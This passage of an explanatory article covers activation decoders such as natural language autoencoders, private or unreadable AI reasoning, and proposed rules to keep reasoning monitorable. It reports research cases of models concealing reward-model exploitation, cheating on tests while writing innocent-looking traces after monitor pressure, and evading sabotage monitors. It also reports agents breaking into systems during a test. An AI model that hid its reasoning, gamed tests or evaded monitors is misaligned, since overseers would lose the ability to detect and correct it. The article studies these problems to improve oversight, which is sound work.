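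A verbaliser writes nonsense if it has never been trained on activations in place of words, so both models first need examples. The researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would be "thinking" about at that point. After training on these pairs, the error was 30 to 40 percent lower than the error from always guessing the average activation. Reinforcement learning increased this reduction to between 60 and 80 percent.

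### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 percent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in 16 percent of runs of a safety test about destructive actions, and in under 1 percent of conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training.

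The researchers decoded 50 random tokens from each response and counted the whole transcript if any one explanation referred to a test, so these percentages don't measure how confident Claude was. One explanation they counted was "Consistent with swebench task format", which may only mean that Claude recognised a familiar kind of problem. The sampling can also miss a lot. In a blackmail test, Claude's own text mentioned the suspicion of being tested more often than the 50 explanations did.

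The measure did move in the expected direction when the researchers made a situation seem more or less like a test. It rose when they pushed Claude's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic never raised it, although several of the decreases were small enough to be noise.

A second experiment tested a model whose hidden motive was already known. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fake documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with an NLA discovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without an NLA, the auditor succeeded in under 3 percent, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

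The auditor therefore still failed at least 85 percent of the time. When it could search the fake documents directly, ordinary text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read, but an overseer with a new model might have to train several NLAs to find the right layer.

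Editing an explanation has given the strongest evidence that explanations can describe something the model uses. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanation did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

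### How much of the text is true?

NLA explanations often contain invented details. One explanation of a poetry prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Explanations are more reliable about themes than specifics, so one might correctly describe a text as about Korean historical records but name a chronicle that isn't in it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means. This approach works less well when the overseer needs a specific fact, such as whether the model plans to copy a log or delete it.

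Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this weakness is built into the method, because an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on individual claims. Let $\tilde{r}(z)$ be the quality of the reconstruction from explanation $z$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed one claim $c$ to a false alternative, which gives $z_{\neg c}$, and calculated the drop:

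$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

The explanations from a publicly released NLA that reads the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. If changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" lowered that to 0.83, the reconstruction would hardly depend on the day. Changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 percent of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Dingeto thinks many of the specifics were never in the activation, in which case the verbaliser had to guess them.

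Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in one released NLA. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned two explanations into activations, and the explanation whose activation was closer to the real one won. The right explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a version of itself with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with guessing.

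A human reader would be in a weaker position than this judge, which could compare each candidate with the real activation. But Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original explanation was true. Since these explanations contain many false details, some comparisons may have been between two false claims.

Developers can train decoders for accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The judge could check only claims about the text the target was reading, so a decoder might learn to be careful about those claims and keep inventing the target's motives.

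Training a decoder for longer can also make its explanations worse. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, explanations got better at naming the method behind a maths answer early in training, then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. A developer who stopped training when the reconstruction score levelled off could end up with a decoder less useful than an earlier version.

The compute NLAs require also limits how overseers can use them. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so decoding every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text. An overseer therefore has to choose a few passages to decode. Bazzani and Mossing tried decoding the average of many activations, which helped with fabrications that ran through a whole passage but diluted a secret that showed up mainly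 at the start of the answer.

### Decoders that answer questions

An NLA's explanation may not mention the subject the overseer wants to know about. An alternative is to train a decoder to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?"

Training the decoder requires questions with known answers. LatentQA, a method from 2024, gets them by putting the relevant fact in the prompt. In one example, a user tells the model to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers take the model's activations from the conversation and train the decoder to answer questions about how the model will behave. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added classification tasks and practice at predicting the surrounding text, and found that each addition improved the decoder. In their main example, a model has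 learned to give hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the decoder reveals both the word and the fact that the model is giving hints about it.

A question-answering decoder, like the reporter in the SmartVault thought experiment, learns only from cases where somebody knows the answer. Overseers have to hope that it stays truthful in cases where nobody knows. The NLA's reconstruction reward doesn't use human labels, so it doesn't directly reward telling people what they already believe.

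Questions can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbaliser into a question-answering decoder, rewording a question could shift its scores by 10 percent. One decoder, asked about a refusal to help bypass an electronic lock, fabricated an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The researchers find such errors harder to spot than an NLA's because the decoder can build a story around the question. Their simple training recipe and single narrow dataset probably made this worse.

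*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports problems with the standard training data and proposes using a better set of conversations, as well as activations from several layers and positions. According to the paper, the biggest future gains are likely to come from a better training task that needs no labels.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two kinds of decoder on models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. The decoders read the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. An AI agent then used the decoders' output to try to work out what the fine-tuning had taught, and each attempt received a grade from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over five attempts.

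| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation Oracle | NLA | Chat access only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The Activation Difference Lens did best on average, and it needs no training because it combines vocabulary projection with other simple techniques. A trained decoder is therefore not always the best choice, even for a job that suits it. The NLA's explanations tended to begin with the genre of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent often mistook this for the main finding.

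### Can a latent reasoner learn to explain itself?

All these decoders have to make sense of a target that nobody trained to be readable. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, trained a latent reasoner to translate its own vectors as part of learning to use them. Their method, Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), uses the same kind of latent steps as Coconut. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

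$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{CoT}}$$

The first is large when the model, given the question and its latent vectors, assigns a low probability to the right answer. The second is large when the same model, given only the latent vectors, assigns a low probability to a written solution from the dataset. Hiding the question during translation stops the model from solving the problem again, so the vectors have to contain the information needed for the translation.

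On the school maths test GSM8k, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way got 42.5 percent right with six latent steps. Coconut scored 30.8 percent, and a model that wrote out over 150 tokens of reasoning scored 64.1 percent. Training the model to explain itself also improved its answers. Without the second penalty, a simpler version of SELR dropped from 35.0 to 34.0 percent on GSM8k and from 46.3 to 40.3 percent on a related test.

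The evidence that the translations describe the model's reasoning is weaker. Zhao and colleagues trained a version for questions about images and had GPT-4o score how well each translation agreed with the model's final answer, from 0 to 1. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take the gap as a sign that the translation reflects real reasoning. But the model learned to produce the dataset's correct solutions, and a model that always tried to write the correct solution would show the same gap, because that solution would agree with right answers and contradict wrong ones. Its translations would then misdescribe its reasoning when it had gone wrong, which is when an overseer most needs them to be accurate.

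On a visual maths test, SELR had an average agreement of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for Heima, an earlier method with separate decoders. Zhao and colleagues credit the improvement to using one model for both jobs, though SELR also trained its vectors to be translatable. Both scores are low, and SELR's translations aren't independent, because the model translates its own vectors. SELR's training also requires a written solution for every problem, which developers wouldn't have for reasoning that a model discovers by trial and error.

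### What does a copy inherit?

An NLA is separate from its target after training, but its verbaliser starts with the target's weights and so inherits the information stored in them. In the auditing experiment, the NLA's explanations sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study behind the planted motive, although no text in the NLA's own training mentioned it. The inherited information made the NLA a better decoder for this model, but it also makes the explanations harder to interpret, because the mention of the study could come from the verbaliser's own weights instead of the activation.

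A copy could inherit the target's motives too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may be honest even if its target isn't, because its training rewards a full description of the activation. The auditing experiment partly supports this, since the verbaliser sometimes revealed a motive that the target had learned to conceal. But training penalises an omission only as much as it harms the reconstruction, so a verbaliser might be able to leave out a short, incriminating detail with almost no penalty. The target in this experiment had also learned to hide its habits from users, which is easier to undo than a plan to mislead whoever reads its activations.

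A decoder trained before the target acquired a secret can't have inherited that secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers for four ordinary models, unchanged, to versions of those models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, depending on the model and word. This is better evidence of independence than the auditing experiment, although a single common word is much easier to name than a plan.

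An explanation may also come mostly from the text the target was reading. A decoder can infer that text from the activation and guess an explanation from it, without learning anything about the target's reasoning. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, activation descriptions added nothing to what the decoder could get from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their basic tests.

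Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that the target seemed to use but couldn't report, such as an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying these facts from NLA explanations than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with the explanations. A decoder can therefore reveal facts that its target can't report, but a stronger model may not need the decoder to find them.

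The verbaliser also picked up stylistic habits from Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the examples for its first stage of training. The prompt asked Opus to imagine a language model's thoughts, and Opus's style remained after the later training. If the verbaliser's output sounds like an inner monologue, an overseer shouldn't take that as evidence that the target was thinking that way.

### Could the English become a code?

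The reconstruction reward would be just as high if the verbaliser wrote gibberish that the reconstructor could decode. In early experiments at Anthropic without the first stage of training, some explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score improved. The researchers now start training with readable examples and add a penalty for moving too far from them. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, attributes the text's readability mostly to the penalty and warns that NLAs trained without it could behave differently.

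Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced reconstruction quality much, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Denamganaï found the same for a released NLA, where rewording an explanation did only 2.1 percent of the damage caused by replacing it with an explanation of a different conversation. These results make it unlikely that much information was hidden in the choice of words or their order.

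A consistent relabelling, such as "tidy the files" for "delete the logs", would survive both a paraphrase and a French translation, so these tests don't rule it out. Dingeto found codes of roughly this kind in small artificial models. Each text came from a template with slots for facts, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser made false statements that the reconstructor relied on. In one case, the verbaliser used a slot whose content the target hadn't read yet, so its statement could not have described the activation.

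Dingeto exposed these codes by using a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims kept their influence, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

The toy models don't show that a large NLA would develop such codes, and the experiment with "reward" and "penalty" is some evidence against it. If "reward" had stood for something unrelated, swapping the words should not have pushed Claude towards odd numbers. But the experiment covered only one concept in one prompt. A developer could run Dingeto's test on a large NLA by training a second reconstructor only on the first-stage examples. This reconstructor would be less accurate, so the developer would have to check that true claims still affected its reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues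 expect that enough training would eventually turn the explanations into a code.

### Finding examples for a private notation

All of these decoders read activations, but a private notation like o3's vocabulary is written text. An overseer could still apply an NLA to the model's activations while it writes the notation, without needing a dictionary. Since NLAs sometimes quote the text they are decoding, part of the explanation might repeat the unreadable symbols. The NLA might also decode these activations poorly because it was trained on ordinary prose. The overseer should first try this on a model trained to write in a known cipher.

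To train a decoder that reads the notation itself, a developer needs examples that connect traces to English. There are several possible sources:

- If the developer created the notation, as with Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the symbols and English solutions from its training can serve as the first pairs.
- An older, readable version of the model could solve the same problems in English. But the two versions may have reasoned differently, so the decoder might learn to write a typical solution, as SELR may have done.
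- The developer could plant facts in the prompt, as LatentQA does. If the prompt gives the name of the server to restart, the decoder can learn to say which server a trace is about. This gives reliable answers about planted facts but not about motives the model developed on its own.
- If the notation drifted gradually, the developer could save many versions of the model along the way. A decoder for one version could label traces from the next, where only a few terms would have changed. Errors would build up over the series, so people would have to check samples against the model's actions.

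Approximate examples may be enough to begin with. The summaries that started NLA training were only guesses at what a model might be thinking, and training on reconstruction then improved on them. A developer could do something similar with text by training a second model to recreate the trace from its English translation. This brings back the relabelling problem, so the developer would also need to run the test with an independent reconstructor.

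The number of examples could be large. Zhao and colleagues trained SELR's maths version on 385,000 problems with written solutions made up of short equations.

### How a decoder goes out of date

Developers keep retraining their models, and each round can change what the activations mean. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested how well NLAs for four models could reconstruct the activations of fine-tuned versions, each trained to hide one of 20 secret words. The score is the fraction of error that reconstruction removes compared with always guessing the average activation. The table shows how much the score changed from the original model to the fine-tuned versions.

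| Model | Change on neutral prompts | Change on prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

An old NLA can evidently still work after light fine-tuning, but in the largest model it lost the most accuracy on the subject the fine-tuning had changed. An overseer who tested the decoder only on neutral prompts would have missed most of that loss. Even so, Llama's scores stayed comparable to those of the original Qwen model, because its NLA had scored higher to begin with.

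Heavier retraining can make a decoder useless. The old NLA no longer worked on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had changed too much after training on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The effect of long reinforcement learning, of the kind that produced o3's vocabulary, could fall anywhere between these cases.

Simple probes can fail even sooner. In Dingeto's small models, they did little better than chance after 1,500 more training steps. The activations still contained the information, but it was arranged differently. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions and used the paired activations to calculate a conversion between them, which restored the probes in all nine cases. The conversion needed no labels, so it would be an easy way to maintain NLAs if it also worked for them. But it can't enable an old decoder to describe something the model learned after the decoder was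 trained.

Continued training can help an NLA adapt. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded their NLA for naming the secret words of six fine-tuned models, then tested the NLA on seven others. For Qwen, the explanations named the right word 35.8 percent of the time, up from 9.2 percent. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

Developers face a trade-off between keeping a decoder current and keeping it independent, as they do when using an earlier version of the model as translator. They could keep both an old and a new verbaliser and investigate where their explanations differ, though some differences would arise because the old one is out of date.

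Another option is to train the target to stay readable. Dingeto attached small classifiers to the target during training and rewarded it for keeping certain facts easy to read from its activations. In the toy models, newly trained verbalisers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, a verbaliser got them right only 44 to 46 percent of the time, but a separate probe could usually distinguish the verbaliser's true claims from its false ones. Developers have to choose the facts beforehand, so this method wouldn't reveal a motive nobody had thought to look for.

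This kind of training rewards the model for making known facts readable, whatever they are. Rewarding it for explanations that look harmless would be very different. Dubach warns that a model trained on its decoder's output could learn to produce activations that decode to harmless-looking explanations while still misbehaving. An NLA is safer to rely on if its explanations have never been used to train the target.

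## Should unreadable encodings be forbidden?

A decoder can miss a motive or invent one, and developers have to keep updating it as the model changes. Some researchers would rather stop developers from using unreadable encodings in the first place. They have proposed three kinds of rule:

- An architecture rule limits how developers may build a model. It could cap opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a human-readable step.
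- A trace rule sets requirements for the reasoning a model writes, such as a particular language or a minimum legibility score.
- A results rule allows any design and any notation, as long as a monitor still catches misbehaviour.

The first two forbid different things:

| What the model does | Cap on opaque serial depth | English traces with a minimum legibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives "watchers" or "scoreboard" a private meaning, as o3 did | Allowed | Probably allowed, because the sentences look normal |
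| Reasons in Yoruba | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Reasons in newly invented tokens | Forbidden if the trace is long | Forbidden |
| Repeats its layers a few times before each word | Allowed up to the cap | Allowed |
| Takes many latent steps and writes only the answer | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the rule also demands a written trace |

Under a results rule, each of these cases depends on whether the developer can tell from the model's traces what it is doing. The rule would allow Yoruba if the developer had a monitor that read it well, and would forbid English if the model's English traces no longer revealed what it was doing.

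### Making a model write in one language

DeepSeek used a simple trace rule when it trained R1, released in January 2025. To avoid the language mixing of R1-Zero, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and the language reward adds the fraction of the trace's words that are in English. A correct trace with 800 English words out of 1,000 scores 1.8, a correct trace entirely in English scores 2, and a wrong one entirely in English scores 1. The language reward can also lower accuracy. Moving from 80 to 100 percent English adds 0.2 points, so the switch raises the model's average score as long as its chance of a right answer falls by less than 20 percentage points. DeepSeek reported that its language reward made the model perform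 slightly worse, but kept it because people found the traces easier to read.

Later work shows how hard it is to measure such a small loss. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who taught models to reason in Greek with examples instead of a reward, compared 15 versions of their training. The best version scored 76.5 on a Greek reasoning test and the original model scored 77.2, but changing only the random seed could move scores by up to 7.7 points. They estimate that a developer would need about 11 runs of each version to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point one. These were fairly small models, and larger ones may vary less from run to run. Still, a developer who compares one run with a language reward and one without it can't tell a slight loss from chance.

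Developers also can't count on a model to change languages when asked. After the Greek training, when the models were explicitly told to think in English, they did so less than half the time. Reinforcement learning raised that rate by 9.1 points, which fell short of the target the researchers had set beforehand.

A language reward is easy to compute because a program can count the words. But "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" would earn the full reward, and so would any sentence about "watchers". To discourage private meanings, a developer would need a grader that judges whether it can follow the reasoning, and training would then reward the model for writing whatever that grader scores highly.

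### Can rewarding the trace teach a model to hide?

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) is the best-known evidence that reading a model's reasoning trace can expose misbehavior. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks that required it to make a set of automatic tests pass. The model found ways to cheat, such as adding a function that skipped every test, and two of its tricks worked in nearly all the training environments until the team patched them. It usually stated its plan in its trace, so a second model, GPT-4o, could catch the cheating by reading the trace.

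The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever GPT-4o flagged its trace. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often, but GPT-4o missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one case, the trace began "Nothing problematic here" and discussed possible bugs, and the model then replaced the test's only check with a line that did nothing.

A hypothetical example shows why this is a bad tradeoff. Without the penalty, a model might cheat in 30 of 100 attempts, and the monitor might catch 27. With the penalty, the model might cheat in 15, and the monitor might catch 1. The penalty would halve cheating but raise undetected cheating from 3 attempts to 14.

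The experiment made concealment easier than it would be in practice. The monitor that affected the reward saw only the trace, so a model could cheat crudely in its actions as long as its trace looked innocent. A monitor that also saw the altered test would probably have caught the cheating in the example above.

OpenAI recommends that developers put no strong pressure on the trace. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) argues that leaving the trace out of the score may not be enough. It describes two ways that training a model to give harmless-looking answers can also make its traces look harmless. The model may carry the habit over from its answers to its traces. It may also be more likely to write a harmless-looking answer after a harmless-looking trace, and training then reinforces both, because the reward for an attempt usually applies to every token in it.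 The paper's remedies include using separate models for the trace and the answer, and applying the penalty for a bad answer only to the answer's tokens.

The boundary is also getting harder to keep. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki points out that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. Developers can cross the boundary by mistake, as Anthropic has disclosed it did.

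None of this shows that every trace rule is dangerous. OpenAI's penalty depended on what the trace revealed. A language reward gives "I'll delete the logs" and "I'll tidy the files" the same score, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to write the second instead of the first. A legibility grader falls between the two. It might give a rambling passage about whether to cheat a low score for being confusing, and so teach the model to leave such passages out. A developer could test for this by adding the same incriminating sentence to clear and confusing traces and checking whether it changes the score.

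OpenAI also found that light pressure can make a model more capable and better behaved, though it warns that developers would struggle to notice when concealment began. Others defend process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as for a good answer. A model trained this way might write out more of its thinking, because it gets no reward for unwritten steps. It might equally learn to write steps that merely look good, and the only way to find out is to test whether the trace still reveals the model's misbehavior.

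Developers can avoid some of the pressure to clean up traces. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise the trace for users, so that the original can stay unpolished. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, declines to recommend in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies publish their internal traces, because companies might then sanitise them for the public. But if the traces stay private, outsiders can't check whether they are readable.

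### Judging the design or the results

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a rule based on results in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026). He thinks unreadable reasoning is dangerous almost entirely because it helps a model hide sabotage, so he argues that companies should test directly for hidden sabotage.

In such a test, the model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, such as planting a flaw in the software it is writing. A monitor of about the same ability watches for suspicious behavior and can use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. The testers first train or prompt the model to do its best at the side task, because they want to measure its ability to cause harm undetected rather than its inclination to do so. The company may use the model internally only if the model fails the side task or the monitor catches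 it.

A company whose model got past the monitor could improve the monitor or undo the change that had weakened it. A results rule doesn't favour written reasoning over other ways of overseeing a model. If ordinary English traces stopped being informative, the rule would push companies to develop better interpretability tools. One participant in the discussion sees this as the rule's main attraction. Larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, even without a new architecture. A results rule would limit that too, unlike a ban on latent reasoning.

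Hubinger considers preparing the model the trickiest part. If the testers train it directly against the monitor for long enough, almost any model might learn to evade it. He suggests applying about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model's normal training does. That pressure is hard to measure, and the choice can change the result. In OpenAI's sabotage tests of Astra, the model did considerably better when it had a step-by-step guide to the side task.

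The main critic in the discussion prefers Hubinger's rule to no rule, but thinks it would apply the test at the worst moment, after the company has paid for the training run and staff have spent months on the model. Everyone then has a reason to read an ambiguous result generously. Undoing a change of architecture means retraining the model, so the critic expects companies to look for cheaper repairs, such as a little extra training to improve the monitoring score. This could make things worse, because OpenAI's experiment suggests that a model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide from it.

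A defender of the results rule replied that researchers are more likely to win the argument once they can show that a technique has damaged monitoring. The critic agreed that evidence helps but doubted that it would arrive in time, because a new architecture might make little difference in its first generation and a large one later. Suppose the first models with the old and new architectures can both silently solve problems that take a person 5 minutes, so a test finds no difference. That time then doubles each generation with the old architecture and triples with the new one. The next generation reaches 10 and 15 minutes, which might still look like noise. Two generations after that, the models reach 40 and 135 minutes, and the company has already built its software, hardware and research plans around the new architecture.

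The critic also objects that sabotage tests cover only misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. People also read traces without knowing what they are looking for, which is how researchers noticed o3's private vocabulary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the attack, says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. A model could pass every sabotage test and still leave investigators with much less to read after an unforeseen incident. The critic adds that latent reasoning might make a model more likely to scheme, which is a separate concern from whether a monitor would notice.

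An architecture rule avoids the problem of timing, since a developer can calculate opaque serial depth from the design before training starts. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether anyone could write such a rule. One thought "neuralese" was too vague a term for binding rules. Another distinguished drift in written reasoning from the development of models with unlimited silent depth. This participant thought drift was certain, though nobody knows how bad it will be, and put the chance of models with unlimited silent depth at about 25 percent. The participant thought such models could quickly become much more dangerous, but that a rule could use their precise mathematical definition. Redwood's later definition of opaque serial depth supports this second view, though its count is misleadingly high for at least one existing model.

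However, depth doesn't measure whether monitoring works, and a company could comply with the cap while its monitors failed for other reasons. OpenAI attributes Astra's decline mostly to greater capability. If that is right, a depth cap would have prevented little of it. The critic therefore suggests adopting both rules, using the architecture rule to keep the worst designs from being trained and the tests to evaluate the models that are.

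### What companies could disclose

The critic also suggests that companies could publish their monitoring results instead of having to reach a pass mark. Companies would have less reason to argue over the method if the score had no automatic consequences. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) describes in detail what they might publish.

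Companies would first report how deep their models are. The report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, because dropping an architecture costs less at that stage than after a full training run. Ideally, companies would also reveal whether their agents share stored activations, since sharing them could let agents communicate without readable text while barely changing the depth.

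Redwood Research offers a second measure that doesn't require knowledge of the architecture. A company would test its models with and without written reasoning and compare the gains. If earlier models gained 5 points without written reasoning for every 10 they gained overall, a new design that adds 4 points overall should add about 2 without written reasoning. If it instead adds 6 without written reasoning, the model has become unusually good at reasoning silently, whatever the cause.

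The second part of the proposal is a review of monitorability, perhaps every six months, in which outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. The sabotage tests would use several levels of preparation, from instructing the model to avoid the monitor to fine-tuning it to do so. This eases the difficulty in Hubinger's rule, because readers would see how the result changes with the level of preparation and wouldn't have to agree on a single correct level.

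Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would convince it that such a design can still be monitored, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. The company would also disclose roughly how much it invests in risky designs, for example as a share of its research computing.

With disclosure, customers, governments and competitors would know a model's depth, though a company could still release a model with a thousand times the depth of its last one. Today they mostly depend on leaks and short statements by executives. When The Information reported on Astra, outsiders had to judge a complicated technical claim from one article and Pachocki's brief reply.

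### What companies and governments have agreed

Companies have so far agreed to recommendations with broad exceptions. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised companies, "all else equal", to prefer architectures that must write out long chains of reasoning, until interpretability tools provide similar insight. With the same qualification, it advised against training reasoning traces to "look nice", and it added that other considerations might override either recommendation.

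About seven months later, OpenAI released Astra, which makes limited use of looping. The Forum's advice is so flexible that it would be difficult to violate, and OpenAI can argue that it complied, because Astra still needs written reasoning for hard problems.

Several OpenAI employees asked for something firmer after the reports about Astra. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, said he would love the leading companies to commit never to train an unmonitorable model at the frontier. Jasmine Wang called for a standard across several companies to avoid neuralese. Micah Carroll argued for shared limits on the loss of monitorability, because nobody benefits from very capable models that can do serious harm undetected. Korbak and Wang mainly wanted an architecture rule, while Carroll's proposal is closer to a results rule. OpenAI has said that it won't accept further losses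 beyond a limit, which it hasn't specified.

Joshua Achiam, who works at the company, disagrees. He thinks written reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard, and that coordinating the industry around it would be a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Achiam's point counts against a permanent ban, but much less against the kind of temporary ban the Forum's wording implies.

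By the end of November 2026, no law or agreement between companies appears to have restricted architectures or traces. The closest thing is an accord that six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to report to an independent committee of the board. The accord resembles a results rule without a pass mark, and it is voluntary. An auditor could also confirm that a monitor was operating as intended even if the monitor had little left to read.

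The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could matter more. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Companies that jointly promised to avoid an efficient architecture would be easy to accuse of the same thing. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord may let companies cooperate on safety without that risk, but the accord is not a law, and a court could disagree.

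Proposed legislation focuses on testing and severe harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An unreadable trace would not be enough to meet that standard. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined further measures, including safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models. A monitoring test like Hubinger's could become one of those thresholds.

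Both parties in Congress support bills that would make developers manage the risks of their most advanced models, but Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Legal scholars have begun to argue for readable reasoning in particular. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise.

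### What a ban would cost

The main drawback of a ban is lost efficiency. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) found that models with greater effective depth reached the same performance with 1.6 times less training compute, in runs of about $10^{20}$ operations. They project that this factor would rise to 3.1 at $10^{26}$ operations, which is closer to the scale of leading models. If they are right, a company that had to keep its models shallow would need about three times the compute to match a rival that didn't at that scale.

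That figure is extrapolated across a millionfold increase in scale, and Vegesna and Dahal are enthusiasts who hope to reach networks of ten million layers. Models kept under a reasonable cap might also get part of the saving. But earlier studies of looped models found real gains too.

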